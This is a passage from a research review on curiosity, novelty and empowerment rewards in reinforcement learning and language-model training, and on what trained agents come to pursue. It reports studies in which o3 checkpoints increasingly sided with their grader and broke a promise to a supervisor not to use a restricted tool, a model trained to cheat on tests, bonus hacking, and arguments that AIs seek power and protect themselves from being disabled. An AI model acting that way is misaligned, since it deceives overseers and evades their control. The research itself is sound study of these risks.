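4. They conclude that variational empowerment is then at its maximum, and that AIXI "emerges as an agent that maximizes empowerment".

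The last step doesn't follow. When D reaches zero, the bound equals I, which is as high as any decoder could make it in the agent's present situation. But the agent may have very little empowerment in that situation.

The maze gives a counterexample. If the reward is 1 for every step in the pit, the best policy is to jump in. Early in training, the agent stands in room 6, where its five-step empowerment is 3.46 bits. If the gap is 1 bit, its variational empowerment is 2.46 bits. By the end of training, the agent predicts its own jump perfectly and the gap is zero. Its policy is now optimal, but it is in the pit, where no action has any effect, so its empowerment and variational empowerment are both zero.

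The second step is also doubtful, because a policy gives the probability of an action before the agent takes it, while a decoder infers the action from its result. Take the faulty lamp that fails one time in ten. If the agent chooses "on" half the time, its policy gives "on" a probability of 50%, but when the lamp is lit, a good decoder gives "on" a probability of 90%. If a prediction of the policy replaces the decoder, the gap no longer measures how well the agent's actions can be inferred from their effects. And if the optimal policy always picks a single best action, those actions carry no information, since there was no uncertainty about them.

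The third step requires the divergence between the learning agent's policy and AIXI's to shrink, but the theorem it relies on shows only that the agent's expected return approaches the best possible return. If two routes to the exit are equally short, AIXI might always take one and the learning agent the other. The divergence between their policies would then never shrink, even though their returns are equal.

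*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* notes that, in a deterministic world, an agent that maximises empowerment goes wherever it can reach the most future states. An ideal reward-seeker goes there only if the reward makes it worthwhile.

Hayashi and Takahashi make a stronger case when they compare two regions that offer the same immediate reward, one where the agent has many actions available and one where it has few. An agent with an explicit empowerment bonus prefers the region with more actions, but the designer built in that preference. AIXI may share it only because it expects more reward later. Hayashi and Takahashi also treat the drive for control as a form of curiosity, although the two lead an ideal agent to opposite choices on the alarm machine.

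### A stand-in for almost any goal

Cannell accepts that self-empowerment is power-seeking and sees an opportunity in it. People reproduce some thirty years after birth, which is around 10¹¹ brain cycles at about 100 per second. No brain could plan for children in any detail that far ahead, so evolution needed a simpler goal that would still lead toward reproduction. Cannell thinks that goal is empowerment, and that our drives for status, knowledge and even fun are mostly approximations to it. The main exceptions are sex and altruism within families.

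The proposal for AI follows from instrumental convergence. If almost every long-range goal requires health, knowledge, wealth and influence, then an AI can serve people's long-range goals without knowing what they are, just by increasing people's power. Cannell considers an AI that maximises its own empowerment to be the dangerous kind that "does not love or hate us, but simply does not care". An AI that maximises people's empowerment would be built almost the same way, except that the calculation would use their future instead of the AI's.

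One worry is that a powerful optimiser will find situations where empowerment and people's real interests diverge. Cannell replies that empowerment is the safest possible proxy, because over a long enough period the best plans for nearly all reasonable goals converge on it. The three loops show that this claim is too strong for empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it. The loops have the most empowerment at every horizon, but an agent with a random goal does better on average with the two rooms.

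Steven Byrnes raises a different problem. People want power so that they can use it for things like friendship, beauty and fun, but an AI that wants people to have power would rather they didn't use it, and would prefer people who don't want to. Byrnes adds that if the AI always wants people to have more power later, there is never a time when it wants them to use it.

Cannell's answer is to have the AI maximise people's empowerment as of a fixed date, such as 2048, so that it has no stake in how they use that power afterwards. The AI could also learn a separate model of what people want in the short term and use empowerment only for the long term. Byrnes grants that a fixed date would avoid this particular problem, but he still expects trouble before then, because an AI can make people more powerful by changing them. For example, if automatic contracts handled cooperation better than trust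 does, an AI that maximised only people's power could install the contracts and remove the feelings of trust and friendship. Cannell would prevent this with a conservative definition of the people whose power counts, so that the AI can't alter them too much.

I find Byrnes's objection the stronger one here.

Each repair requires designers to specify something about what people value: their short-term wants, how patient they are, and which changes would make them different people. Empowerment was appealing because designers could leave all of this out. Byrnes suspects that once those additions were good enough, the empowerment term would be unnecessary or even harmful. He says he has no idea how he would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle, and he doubts that an AI would learn a precise enough concept of empowerment by itself.

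### Rewarding an AI for people's options

Researchers have tried, on a small scale, rewarding a machine for increasing a person's empowerment instead of its own. Salge and Polani discussed this in 2017 for one robot and one person, as a possible replacement for Asimov's three laws of robotics. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* cites games in which a computer player that minimised a person's empowerment behaved like an enemy, and others in which one that maximised it behaved like a helpful companion.

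Cannell describes tests by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant tried to keep as many states as possible within a leader's reach, without knowing what the leader wanted. In a grid world, the assistant opened a door for the leader. When it planned far enough ahead, it also stepped aside to let the leader into a tunnel with a large reward at the end. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the tunnel because the leader would have fewer options inside. In a game of tag, these assistants protected their leader better than assistants trained directly by supervised learning.

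The blocked tunnel shows how an AI can restrict people in the name of their options. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, try to avoid such failures by counting the goals a person can actually reach. They revised the measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026). Let C be the probability that a person reaches a given goal, reduced for any delay. With the setting they recommend, the person's power is

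I = log₂ (sum of C² over all possible goals)

Squaring C gives more weight to reliable control. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes scores log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, can reach each outcome at most half the time. The sum is then 4 × (½)² = 1, which gives a score of 0 bits, whereas empowerment is 1 bit in both cases.

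The AI also needs a rule for combining people, because it can empower one person at another's expense. Suppose two people have 3 bits each, and the AI could raise one to 10 bits by lowering the other to 2. The sum rises from 6 to 12, so an AI that maximised the sum would do it. Heitzig and Potham instead use

P = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−I) over all people)

in its simplest setting. P is 2 before the change and 1.99 after it, so the AI leaves things as they are. However much the first person gained, P would stay below 2. The rule gives almost no weight to people who are already very powerful, which is meant to stop the AI from concentrating power in a few hands.

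Heitzig and Potham predict from these formulas and some stylised situations that the AI would follow orders, accept correction, avoid irreversible changes, share resources fairly and respect social norms. Their 2025 version shows how one of these behaviours could arise. It assumes that people expect the worst action the AI hasn't ruled out, so the AI can increase people's power by making promises. For example, a person might have two buttons and a robot that can bring tea or coffee. If the robot ignores the buttons and always brings tea, the person has 0 bits of power. If it labels the buttons and commits to obeying them, the person can have either drink and has 1 bit, and the robot doesn't have to guess which drink they want.

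These are predictions about an objective, and both papers are mainly theoretical. The 2026 paper leaves large-scale estimation and testing to a companion paper. The AI also needs an accurate model of how people act on their goals. In the 2025 version, this model allows people's rationality to depend on the situation, which gives the AI an incentive to move them into situations where they pursue their goals more effectively. It might do this by giving them clear information or by changing the people themselves, which is what Byrnes fears.

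The measure also covers harmful goals, since every possible state of the world belongs to some goal. The rule for combining people's power partly protects against this, because one person's ability to hurt others tends to reduce their power.

An AI rewarded for increasing people's options instead of its own still has reasons to seek power for itself. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to protect itself from harm and disempowerment, since it can't help anyone once it is disabled. Cannell expects altruistic and selfish AIs to start with very similar plans, and concedes that people may not be able to tell them apart by what they say or do.

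## What do agents trained on these rewards actually learn to pursue?

The training program uses the reward only to adjust the network's weights, and whatever the network pursues afterwards results from those adjustments. Calculations about ideal agents are therefore not enough to show what a trained network will pursue.

### What a reward does to a network

Alexander Turner argues that a reward strengthens whatever computation came before it. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. When the person presses the button, the network has been processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up. Even if the robot later works out that the button causes this strengthening, it has no reason to seize the button, because training has never strengthened plans about buttons. A robot that cares about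 clearing rubbish could also foresee that pressing the button would make it care about something else.

One reply is that training selects networks that get high reward, so it should produce networks that pursue reward. Turner answers that evolution selected people for passing on their genes without making this their main concern. Selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for anything that always comes with it, such as reaching the only green room in the earlier example.

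The writer Gwern disagrees and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, according to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*. Planning agents are the clearest case. The Mountain Car agent described earlier, which searched up to 100 steps ahead for information gain, calculated that gain every time it chose an action, so information gain was its goal by design. A simple training algorithm can also produce a network that has learned to run its own search for reward. Turner limits his claim to policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment. He has since conceded that language models can already think about reward when they start reinforcement learning, so experiments are needed to answer the question for them.

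Turner's argument is strongest for the two largest studies of curiosity-driven behaviour discussed here. Both used PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm of the kind he has in mind, and trained agents whose only input was the screen.

### A goal the network can't represent

A network can learn to reach cheese because the cheese is on the screen. Whether a room is new often isn't.

In an example from Mutti and colleagues, an agent starts in a hallway between two rooms. When it returns to the hallway after visiting one room, an agent without memory can't tell which room it just left, so it picks the unvisited one at most half the time. Training on a novelty bonus can't improve on that, so this network can't learn the goal of going where it has not been, even though the bonus rewards exactly that.

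The novelty bonus shifts the network's preferences as the visit counts change, but the record of what is new stays in the training program. If someone freezes the weights, the agent keeps the preferences it had at that moment.

Such a network might instead learn to pursue something visible that accompanied new observations during training. If most new rooms lay behind doors, for example, heading for doors would have earned high rewards. The network might also learn to seek moving objects, which produce images the predictor has rarely seen, or to stay alive, which keeps the agent away from the familiar opening screen. This is inference, since no experiment discussed here shows that a curiosity-trained network adopted any of these goals. The main support comes from Langosco and colleagues, whose agents learned to head for a corner when the reward was for cheese.

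The inference is weaker when the screen shows what happened earlier. In Breakout, the missing bricks show what the player has already hit. Burda and colleagues point out that in Montezuma's Revenge, the screen shows how many keys the agent is carrying but not which doors it has opened.

Memory also helps. The Kempner Institute's *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* reports that agents with recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, developed structured exploration and a memory for patches, and that this was detectable only with analysis tools inspired by neuroscience. Such a network could learn to go where it has not been in the current episode. But if its memory starts blank in each episode, it cannot track a bonus that counts visits over all of training.

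Agents that receive the visit counts as an input have neither problem. When Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave such agents a false table of counts, the agents headed for the one cell it marked as unvisited. This is good evidence that a network can learn to pursue novelty when its input includes the counts.

### Fifty-four environments with curiosity alone

In 2018, Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction-error curiosity in 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated-robot tasks, a two-player version of Pong and two 3D mazes. They used the game scores only to evaluate the agents.

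They also removed the signal that tells the learning algorithm an episode has ended. That signal ends the return at death, so any agent with positive rewards has a reason to survive. For example, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough for a high score in Breakout. Without the signal, death is treated as another step, which takes the agent back to the start of the game.

A small calculation shows why the agent may still avoid dying. Suppose each step in familiar territory brings a bonus of 0.1, each step at the edge of what the agent knows brings 1, and γ = 0.99. An agent at the edge expects a return of 100. If it dies and needs 50 steps to get back, it loses

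0.9 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) / 0.01 ≈ 36

Now suppose the agent is in a familiar dead end, where it expects a return of only 10. If the edge is 50 steps from the start of the game, dying raises its return to about 64, so it should die as soon as possible. With the end-of-episode signal, death would be worth 0 in both cases, so the agent would always avoid it.

Burda and colleagues saw their agents avoid death, and their explanation is that a restart returns the agent to a part of the game it can already predict well. In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as play goes on, and losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times.

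The curious agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games when they used features from an inverse model, and in 70% when they used features from a fixed random network. In some games their scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score itself. The Mario agent did much better when the researchers raised the number of parallel copies of the game from 128 to 2,048, and it discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated ant developed something like walking. When curious agents played both sides of Pong, the rallies grew so long that the emulator broke and began changing the background colours at random.

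In some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent could do worse than random play. Burda and colleagues attribute this to poor exploration or to scores that have little to do with exploring. They suggest that curiosity works in other games because designers lead players towards new things and award points along the way.

A high score is weak evidence of what the agent was pursuing. A Breakout agent would score well whether it pursued complicated brick patterns, pursued contact between ball and paddle, or just tried not to lose the ball. The survival result is more informative, but it concerns restarts. These agents never faced a shutdown that would end their experience, and a network that learned to avoid the opening screen might treat a shutdown quite differently.

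### Montezuma's Revenge and the skulls

In the paper on random network distillation (RND), Burda and colleagues trained agents on the RND bonus alone in Montezuma's Revenge, whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. These agents consistently found more than half the rooms. They explored more when the return they maximized included bonuses earned after "game over", and one such run reached 21 rooms.

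The researchers explain this with a player called Alice, who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. If "game over" cut her future return to zero, she would be too cautious to try. In reality she loses only the time it takes to replay familiar rooms.

They then combined the bonus with the game's own reward. The table gives average final scores on six games with sparse rewards. Every agent in the table also received the game reward.

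| Game | RND bonus | Prediction-error bonus | No bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

The prediction-error agent did badly in Montezuma's Revenge because it kept moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so the agent's model could never predict whether one more step near a doorway would take it through. This is the noisy-TV problem occurring in an ordinary game.

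Once the RND agent had collected all the game rewards it could reliably get, it often kept playing with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!. They suggest that dangerous moments are hard to reach and survive, so the agent's experience contains few of them and the bonus stays high. In one episode they plotted, the bonus also jumped several times when the agent lost a life.

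This agent may have learned to like danger, but the bonus was still training it at the time, and a bonus that stays high near skulls can sustain the behaviour without any lasting goal. One could help settle the question by freezing a copy of the network, putting it in a room with a skull it had passed thousands of times and a harmless object it had never seen, and checking which one it approached.

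The same agents showed little sign of keeping options open. To finish the first level, the player has to enter a room behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once, so the player must leave two easier doors shut and give up the immediate reward for opening them. The RND agents rarely stumbled on this strategy. Part of the reason may be the bonus's discount factor of 0.99, which makes a discovery 500 steps away count for less than 1% of its value. But raising the factor to 0.999 made performance worse. By contrast, Langosco and colleagues' chest-opening agent, which had no novelty bonus, collected keys it couldn't use. Whether an agent saves keys seems to depend more on which behavior was rewarded in its training than on whether the reward was for novelty.

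### After the bonus ends

A bonus can fade while training continues, or designers can remove it. The two may leave different habits behind.

As a novelty bonus fades, an agent can lose the behaviour it learned from it. In the runs without game reward, Burda and colleagues found that agents scored best when interacting with objects such as keys. Four of the five runs in the best setting reached a score of 6,700. The scores did not stay high, because the agents had no incentive to repeat familiar interactions and training shifted them towards larger bonuses for something new elsewhere. Letting the bonus run past "game over" gave a smaller advantage when the agents also received game reward, and the researchers suggest that the game reward was preserving useful behaviour.

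Removing the bonus takes away that pull. Suppose it has taught a network to make a detour in 95% of episodes, and training then continues on task reward alone. In the simplest policy-gradient method, with a step size of 1, each update changes the log-odds of the detour by

p(1 − p)Δ

where p is the probability of the detour and Δ is the task reward it adds, which is negative if the detour has a cost. The table shows roughly how many updates it takes before the agent makes the detour only half the time.

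| Task reward lost by the detour | Starting from 95% | Starting from 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 250 updates | 1,080 updates |
| 0.01 | 2,480 updates | 10,800 updates |
| 0 | No change | No change |

A habit that doesn't reduce the agent's reward can therefore last indefinitely, and a strong habit takes longer to unlearn because the agent seldom tries anything else. Real networks share weights between situations, so training in other situations could still erase the detour or spread it. Brown and Young found that early preferences survive a change of target, which suggests that such habits persist, though their agents had no curiosity bonus.

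In the closest experiment in the 54-environment study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity in the first level of Super Mario Bros., then continued training them in another level with the bonus still on. The earlier training helped both types of agent in the second level, which looks much like the first. In the third level, which has night colours instead of day colours, it helped only the agent with inverse-model features. Some of what the agents learned was evidently useful in other levels, but this doesn't show that they carried over a goal, because an agent can keep a skill such as jumping without keeping any particular reason to use it.

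None of the studies discussed here removed a curiosity bonus, continued training the same network on a task, and then tested which of its earlier preferences survived. Designers who use curiosity only to get training started need that information.

### Models that side with their grader

The best recent evidence that reward itself can become a target comes from language models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers want, behaviour alone can't show whether a model is reward-seeking.

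The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and the developers prefer the opposite. A second copy read documents with the preferences swapped. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, they define the grader gap as

gap = rate of style f when the grader prefers f − rate of style f when the grader prefers the opposite

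Using two copies matters because documents about a style could make a model use it more often just by mentioning it. The subtraction removes most of that effect. A test of the method used three models, one trained to flatter the user, one the grader and one the developer's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

One study tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, while the gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little. In another test, a model had promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

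| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Another model, gpt-oss-120b, had a grader gap of 33 points on coding style. The gap was 86 points for a version that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests.

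Training on reward doesn't always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Whether it appears seems to depend on something about the model or its training, but two model families are too few to identify what.

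These results transfer poorly to game-playing agents trained on curiosity. To distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking, Meinke (2026) uses the well-known game agent whose boat spins in circles (*Alex Meinke's Shortform*). That agent earns high reward in a way nobody intended, but it has no concept of a reward model, so it can't be seeking a reward model's approval. The same is surely true of the agent that jumps over skulls. It never sees the predictor's error, and nothing in its training would have taught it that a predictor exists. A language model rewarded for novelty could know about its reward, so Højmark and colleagues' findings are a real warning about such models.

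### Why variety in training matters

Training a network in thousands of mazes instead of one affects which goals it is likely to learn, because it needs something that works in all of them and can't rely on memorising a single route.

The essay *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to explore when agents learn to seek reward. The model divides an agent's attempts into those that reason about reward and those that rely on local know-how. The agent gets better at each approach the more it uses it, and some of the improvement carries over to similar environments. In a single environment, reasoning about reward becomes dominant only if it starts out more effective or improves faster. As the number of environments grows, the approach whose skill carries over better gains an advantage. The less likely the agent is to reason about reward at the start, the more varied the environments must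 be for reasoning about reward to become dominant.

The essay relies on strong assumptions, such as that getting better at one approach never helps with the other. According to the essay, reward-seeking need not appear even in an endless training run, since a network could in principle store a table of good actions for every environment without representing reward.

The argument also applies to other strategies that work in many environments. Suppose an agent can memorise the way through one maze in 1,000 episodes, or learn in 20,000 episodes to try unopened doors, which works in every maze. Memorising 10 mazes takes 10,000 episodes, half as many as learning the general strategy, but memorising 100 takes 100,000, five times as many. The two take the same number of episodes at 20 mazes.

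In the 54-environment study, each agent trained on parallel copies of a single environment, so it probably had little to gain from learning a general goal, such as finding new things, or a general stand-in for that goal, such as staying alive. These agents' behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent would behave if it were trained on a curiosity reward in thousands of different environments.

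*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying which training pressures make a trait more common. It might show whether a curiosity bonus directly strengthens an agent's tendency to survive or seek out doors, or whether these tendencies spread because they help the agent earn some other reward.

### An experiment that would measure the goal

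None of the studies discussed here directly measured the goal domain of an agent trained on curiosity alone without access to its own visit record. Researchers might do so by adapting the contrastive method, which gives two copies of a model different beliefs about a grader. They could instead give two copies of a curious agent different pasts.

The researchers would train groups of agents in thousands of randomly generated mazes, each group with a count bonus, RND, information gain or empowerment. A control group would train on task reward alone. Each group would include networks with and without memory. The researchers would then freeze the weights so that no bonus could change the agents further.

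In the main test, they would steer one copy into the left room and back to the hallway, and the other copy into the right room and back. The measure is

history gap = rate of going left after visiting the right room − rate of going left after visiting the left room

A perfect novelty-seeker scores 1, and an agent that always returns to the room it knows scores −1. A network without memory must score 0, which checks the set-up. With 400 trials for each past, the standard error of the gap is at most 3.5 percentage points. Researchers would have to repeat the test on many separately trained networks, because networks trained on the same reward can learn different things.

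A second version would keep the observations identical and vary only the agent's actions, for instance by having it press against different walls on the way. If the agent's later choices still differed, its goal would depend on its actions as well as its observations.

Further tests would show whether an agent pursues novelty itself or something that accompanied it in training. The table lists each goal and the behavior expected from an agent that has only that goal.

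| Learned goal | A door to a familiar room, or a plain opening to a new one | A fatal jump that restarts the agent in a new area | A hub of familiar rooms, or a dead end with one new room |
|---|---|---|---|
| See what it has not seen | Opening | Jumps | Dead end |
| Go through doors | Door | No preference | Whichever has more doors |
| Stay alive | No preference | Refuses | No preference |
| Keep options open | No preference if both rooms lead to equally many places | Jumps only if the new area offers more options | Hub |

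The last column matters most for power-seeking because it shows what the agent does when it must choose between novelty and open options, which usually go together during training. If an agent trained only on novelty chose the hub, it would have learned to pursue open options as an end rather than as a means to novelty. The researchers could then train the same networks on an ordinary task without any bonus and repeat every test to see whether that preference persists.

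## How are these rewards used to train language models?

A language model working on a hard maths problem is much like the beginner in the maze. It may write thousands of words, and it gets a reward only if the final answer is right. Developers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a program can check each answer. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from that question.

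### Training narrows the answers a model tries

Researchers measure the range of a model's answers with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of its attempts and another in 2%. Its average pass@1 is 26% and its average pass@256 is 99.7%. If training raises the first success rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

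Real models show a milder version of this. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a model for 20 passes through a set of maths problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is almost certain to solve it in 256, but training keeps reinforcing whichever solutions it samples most. The trained model solved some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the original had solved.

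The narrowing also spreads to questions the model has never solved, even though there are no correct answers to reinforce there. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* that models in training tried fewer different answers to unsolved questions than the original model did in the same number of attempts.

### Surprise at the model's own words

Prediction-error curiosity doesn't carry over directly to text. After the model writes a token (a word or part of one), the next state is just the old text plus that token, so there is nothing to predict. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward the model for choices that it considered unlikely itself:

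B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ | question, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and π is the probability the model gave to each one. B is 0.11 if the model gave every token a probability of 0.9, and 0.51 if it gave every token a probability of 0.6.

A model could raise B by writing nonsense, so Dai and colleagues cap the bonus:

total reward = r + ω · min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here r is the reward for correctness, α scales the surprise, κ sets the cap, and ω is a weight that shrinks during training. Suppose r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with ω = α = 1 and κ = 4. Correct answers then score between 1 and 1.25, and wrong ones score between −1 and −0.75, with the most confident mistakes scoring lowest.

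With this bonus, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 50.6 on four maths benchmarks, compared with 48.2 for GRPO alone. On AIME 2024, pass@16 rose from 41.9% to 48.5%, a gain of about two questions on an exam with only 30. The improvement depended on reducing the bonus during training. With ω constant, the average was 48.2, the same as with no bonus. The best schedule kept ω high early on and then cut it abruptly.

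Dai and colleagues also tried a bonus based on disagreement within the critic, the part of the PPO training algorithm that estimates how much reward a partly written answer will receive. They gave the critic several outputs, trained each on its own sample of the data, and set the bonus equal to the standard deviation of the estimates. The average score rose from 46.5 to 48.6 with 16 outputs but hardly changed with two. The disagreement shrank during training, and they proved that it estimates a pseudo-count bonus in a simplified linear setting.

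### Counting final answers

Counting whole solutions is difficult because hardly any two are word for word the same. Dai and colleagues sorted solutions into groups using numerical summaries of the text, but most landed in the same few groups. Song and colleagues count only the final answers, of which the original models gave fewer than 50 different ones per question on average. If the model has given answer a to question x N times over the whole of training, the bonus is

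b = min(1, 1/√N(x, a))

The bonus helped the models solve more training questions, but it did not reliably raise their test scores. Its square root suits noisy measurements, but a maths checker isn't noisy, so one attempt is enough to show that an answer is wrong. Song and colleagues suspect that returning to wrong answers does harm.

An improved version subtracts a constant from the bonus. If the constant is 0.5, an answer earns a bonus the first three times it appears and a penalty from the fifth time on. This version switches the bonus off when every answer in the group is correct, because the model would otherwise lose reward for repeating the right answer. A separate method ignores past answers and penalises each answer in proportion to how many others in its group match it. The table gives final test scores for models trained on the same set of competition problems.

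| Bonus | Llama 8B, pass@1 | Llama 8B, pass@32 | Qwen 7B, pass@1 | Qwen 7B, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 36.2% | 39.9% | 58.0% |
| Plain count | 20.8% | 38.8% | 39.2% | 58.0% |
| Count minus a constant | 24.2% | 39.3% | 41.9% | 58.9% |
| Penalty for repeats in the group | 22.7% | 41.0% | 41.2% | 59.4% |

The two kinds of history leave different loopholes. A model could collect a large count bonus by giving the same rare answer eight times in one group, or avoid the penalty for repeats by giving the same eight wrong answers in every group. To prevent what they call bonus hacking, Song and colleagues apply the update to the reasoning but not to the final answer. Otherwise, a model could probably earn the bonus by attaching an unusual number to any argument.

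### Distance between internal representations

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure novelty inside the network. As the model writes, each token produces a long list of numbers in the network's last layer. They average these lists over the answer and compress the result to get a vector h. The bonus is

b = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + the sum of hhᵀ over all answers in the group

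Σ is a matrix that records which directions the group's answers cover, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant. Suppose three answers have h = (1, 0) and a fourth has h = (0, 1). With λ close to zero, the first three each get a bonus of about 1/3 and the fourth gets about 1. This matches a bonus of 1/N, where N is the number of answers in the group with the same h, but the matrix form also accounts for partial similarity between answers.

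A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this bonus did as well on AIME 2024 in 80 attempts as a GRPO-trained one did in 256. The bonus also prevented the usual drop in pass@k at high k.

The same formula can be useful without any training. From a large pool of finished answers, a program picks the ones least like those it has already picked and sends them to the checker. In a test on protein sequences, this method took 6.7 checks on average to find a plausible protein, compared with 240.3 for random picking. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't give the model a goal.

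It is less clear whether these measures detect differences in reasoning. *Rebellious Student* (2026) argues that text similarity and answer counts capture surface variation. That objection applies to *ExTra* (2026), which scores novelty by the distance between numerical summaries of sentences. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) extends the bonus from Tuyls and colleagues to tasks without checkable answers and adds a second bonus inspired by Schmidhuber's compression progress. Rewarding novelty is riskier on these tasks because no checker can rule out answers that are merely strange.

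### Keeping the explorer separate

The most thorough recent test suggests keeping the bonus away from the model that people will use. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, start with two copies of a model, an explorer and a student:

1. The explorer trains on correctness plus a novelty bonus, which it receives only for correct answers. The bonus is random network distillation (RND), applied to the explorer's own hidden states.
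2. A filter keeps the shortest correct solution to each problem, up to 500 in all.
3. The student learns to imitate these solutions, then trains on correctness alone.
4. The student becomes the starting point for the next round, and the old explorer is no longer needed.

The bonus is given only for correct answers. Giving it for every answer made training unstable because the explorer could earn reward for "novel garbage". The table shows Qwen3-4B's average scores on five maths benchmarks.

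| Training | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 61.1% | 79.9% |
| Correctness only | 62.6% | 81.1% |
| Correctness only, four times as long | 63.6% | 82.8% |
| Correctness plus novelty in one model | 62.2% | 80.8% |
| Explorer and student, four rounds | 66.5% | 87.6% |

Training a single model with the bonus slightly lowered its maths scores compared with training on correctness alone. The model also scored below its starting level on tests of general knowledge, logic and instruction-following. A maths reward can't correct this damage, because a model could lose most of its general knowledge and still solve equations. The drops were modest, and the bonus had a constant weight. Dai and colleagues got no average gain from a constant weight either, so a bonus that fades during training might have done better.

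The student acquires some of the explorers' variety. By the fourth round, it used nearly as wide a range of solution strategies as they did, although it was never trained with a reward for variety.

### Choosing lessons instead of rewarding progress

Learning progress can guide training without becoming a reward. In *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), a language-model agent practises tasks in a small text world, and a separately trained copy of the model estimates its chance of success, C, on each task. The program picks tasks in proportion to

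|C now − C some time ago|

with some random choices mixed in. If the agent's chance of success on a task has risen from 20% to 50%, the task scores 0.3. A task it has mastered scores 0, as does one it still can't do at all. A task on which it has slipped from 90% to 60% scores 0.3 too, so the agent gets to practise what it is forgetting. Because the estimator is itself a language model, success on one task changes its estimates for tasks with similar descriptions. Among the methods that did not rely on experts to group the tasks, only this one led to an agent that mastered them all.

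The agent's reward in this system is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the program rewarded it for the score above, the agent could earn reward by forgetting a task and relearning it. It gains nothing by doing so when the score only selects the next lesson. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, also treats the choice of training problems and rewards for novelty as separate strategies. Lesson choice can still affect what an agent learns to pursue, since it determines which situations the agent trains in. Chen and colleagues' proposed remedy for narrowing also changes the choice of problems, shifting training towards those that could still add to pass@k.

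### What a model could learn to pursue

The next table compares what each score depends on and how it is used. It includes one more bonus, from *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which rewards a model for consulting a textbook through a tool, but only if its final answer is correct.

| Score | History it depends on | Can the model see that history? | What happens to it |
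|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise at own words | None beyond the current weights | No | Fades during training |
| Critic disagreement | All of training, through the critic's weights | No | Designed to fade |
| Answer counts | All of training | No | Stays until training ends |
| Penalty for repeats | One group | No | Stays until training ends |
| Hidden-state distance | One group | No | Stays until training ends |
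| Explorer's RND bonus | The explorer's current run | No | Never applied to the student |
| Textbook bonus | One attempt | Yes | Fades during training |
| Learning progress | Recent training | No | Never used as a reward |

No bonus operates after release, so it can affect the released model only through the weights. Like the agent without memory in the hallway, a model that can't see its earlier answers can't learn to give one it has never given before. It can still learn to spread its guesses more widely or to prefer unusual methods. The textbook bonus is different because the model's tool calls are part of the text it reads, so it could represent looking things up as a goal.

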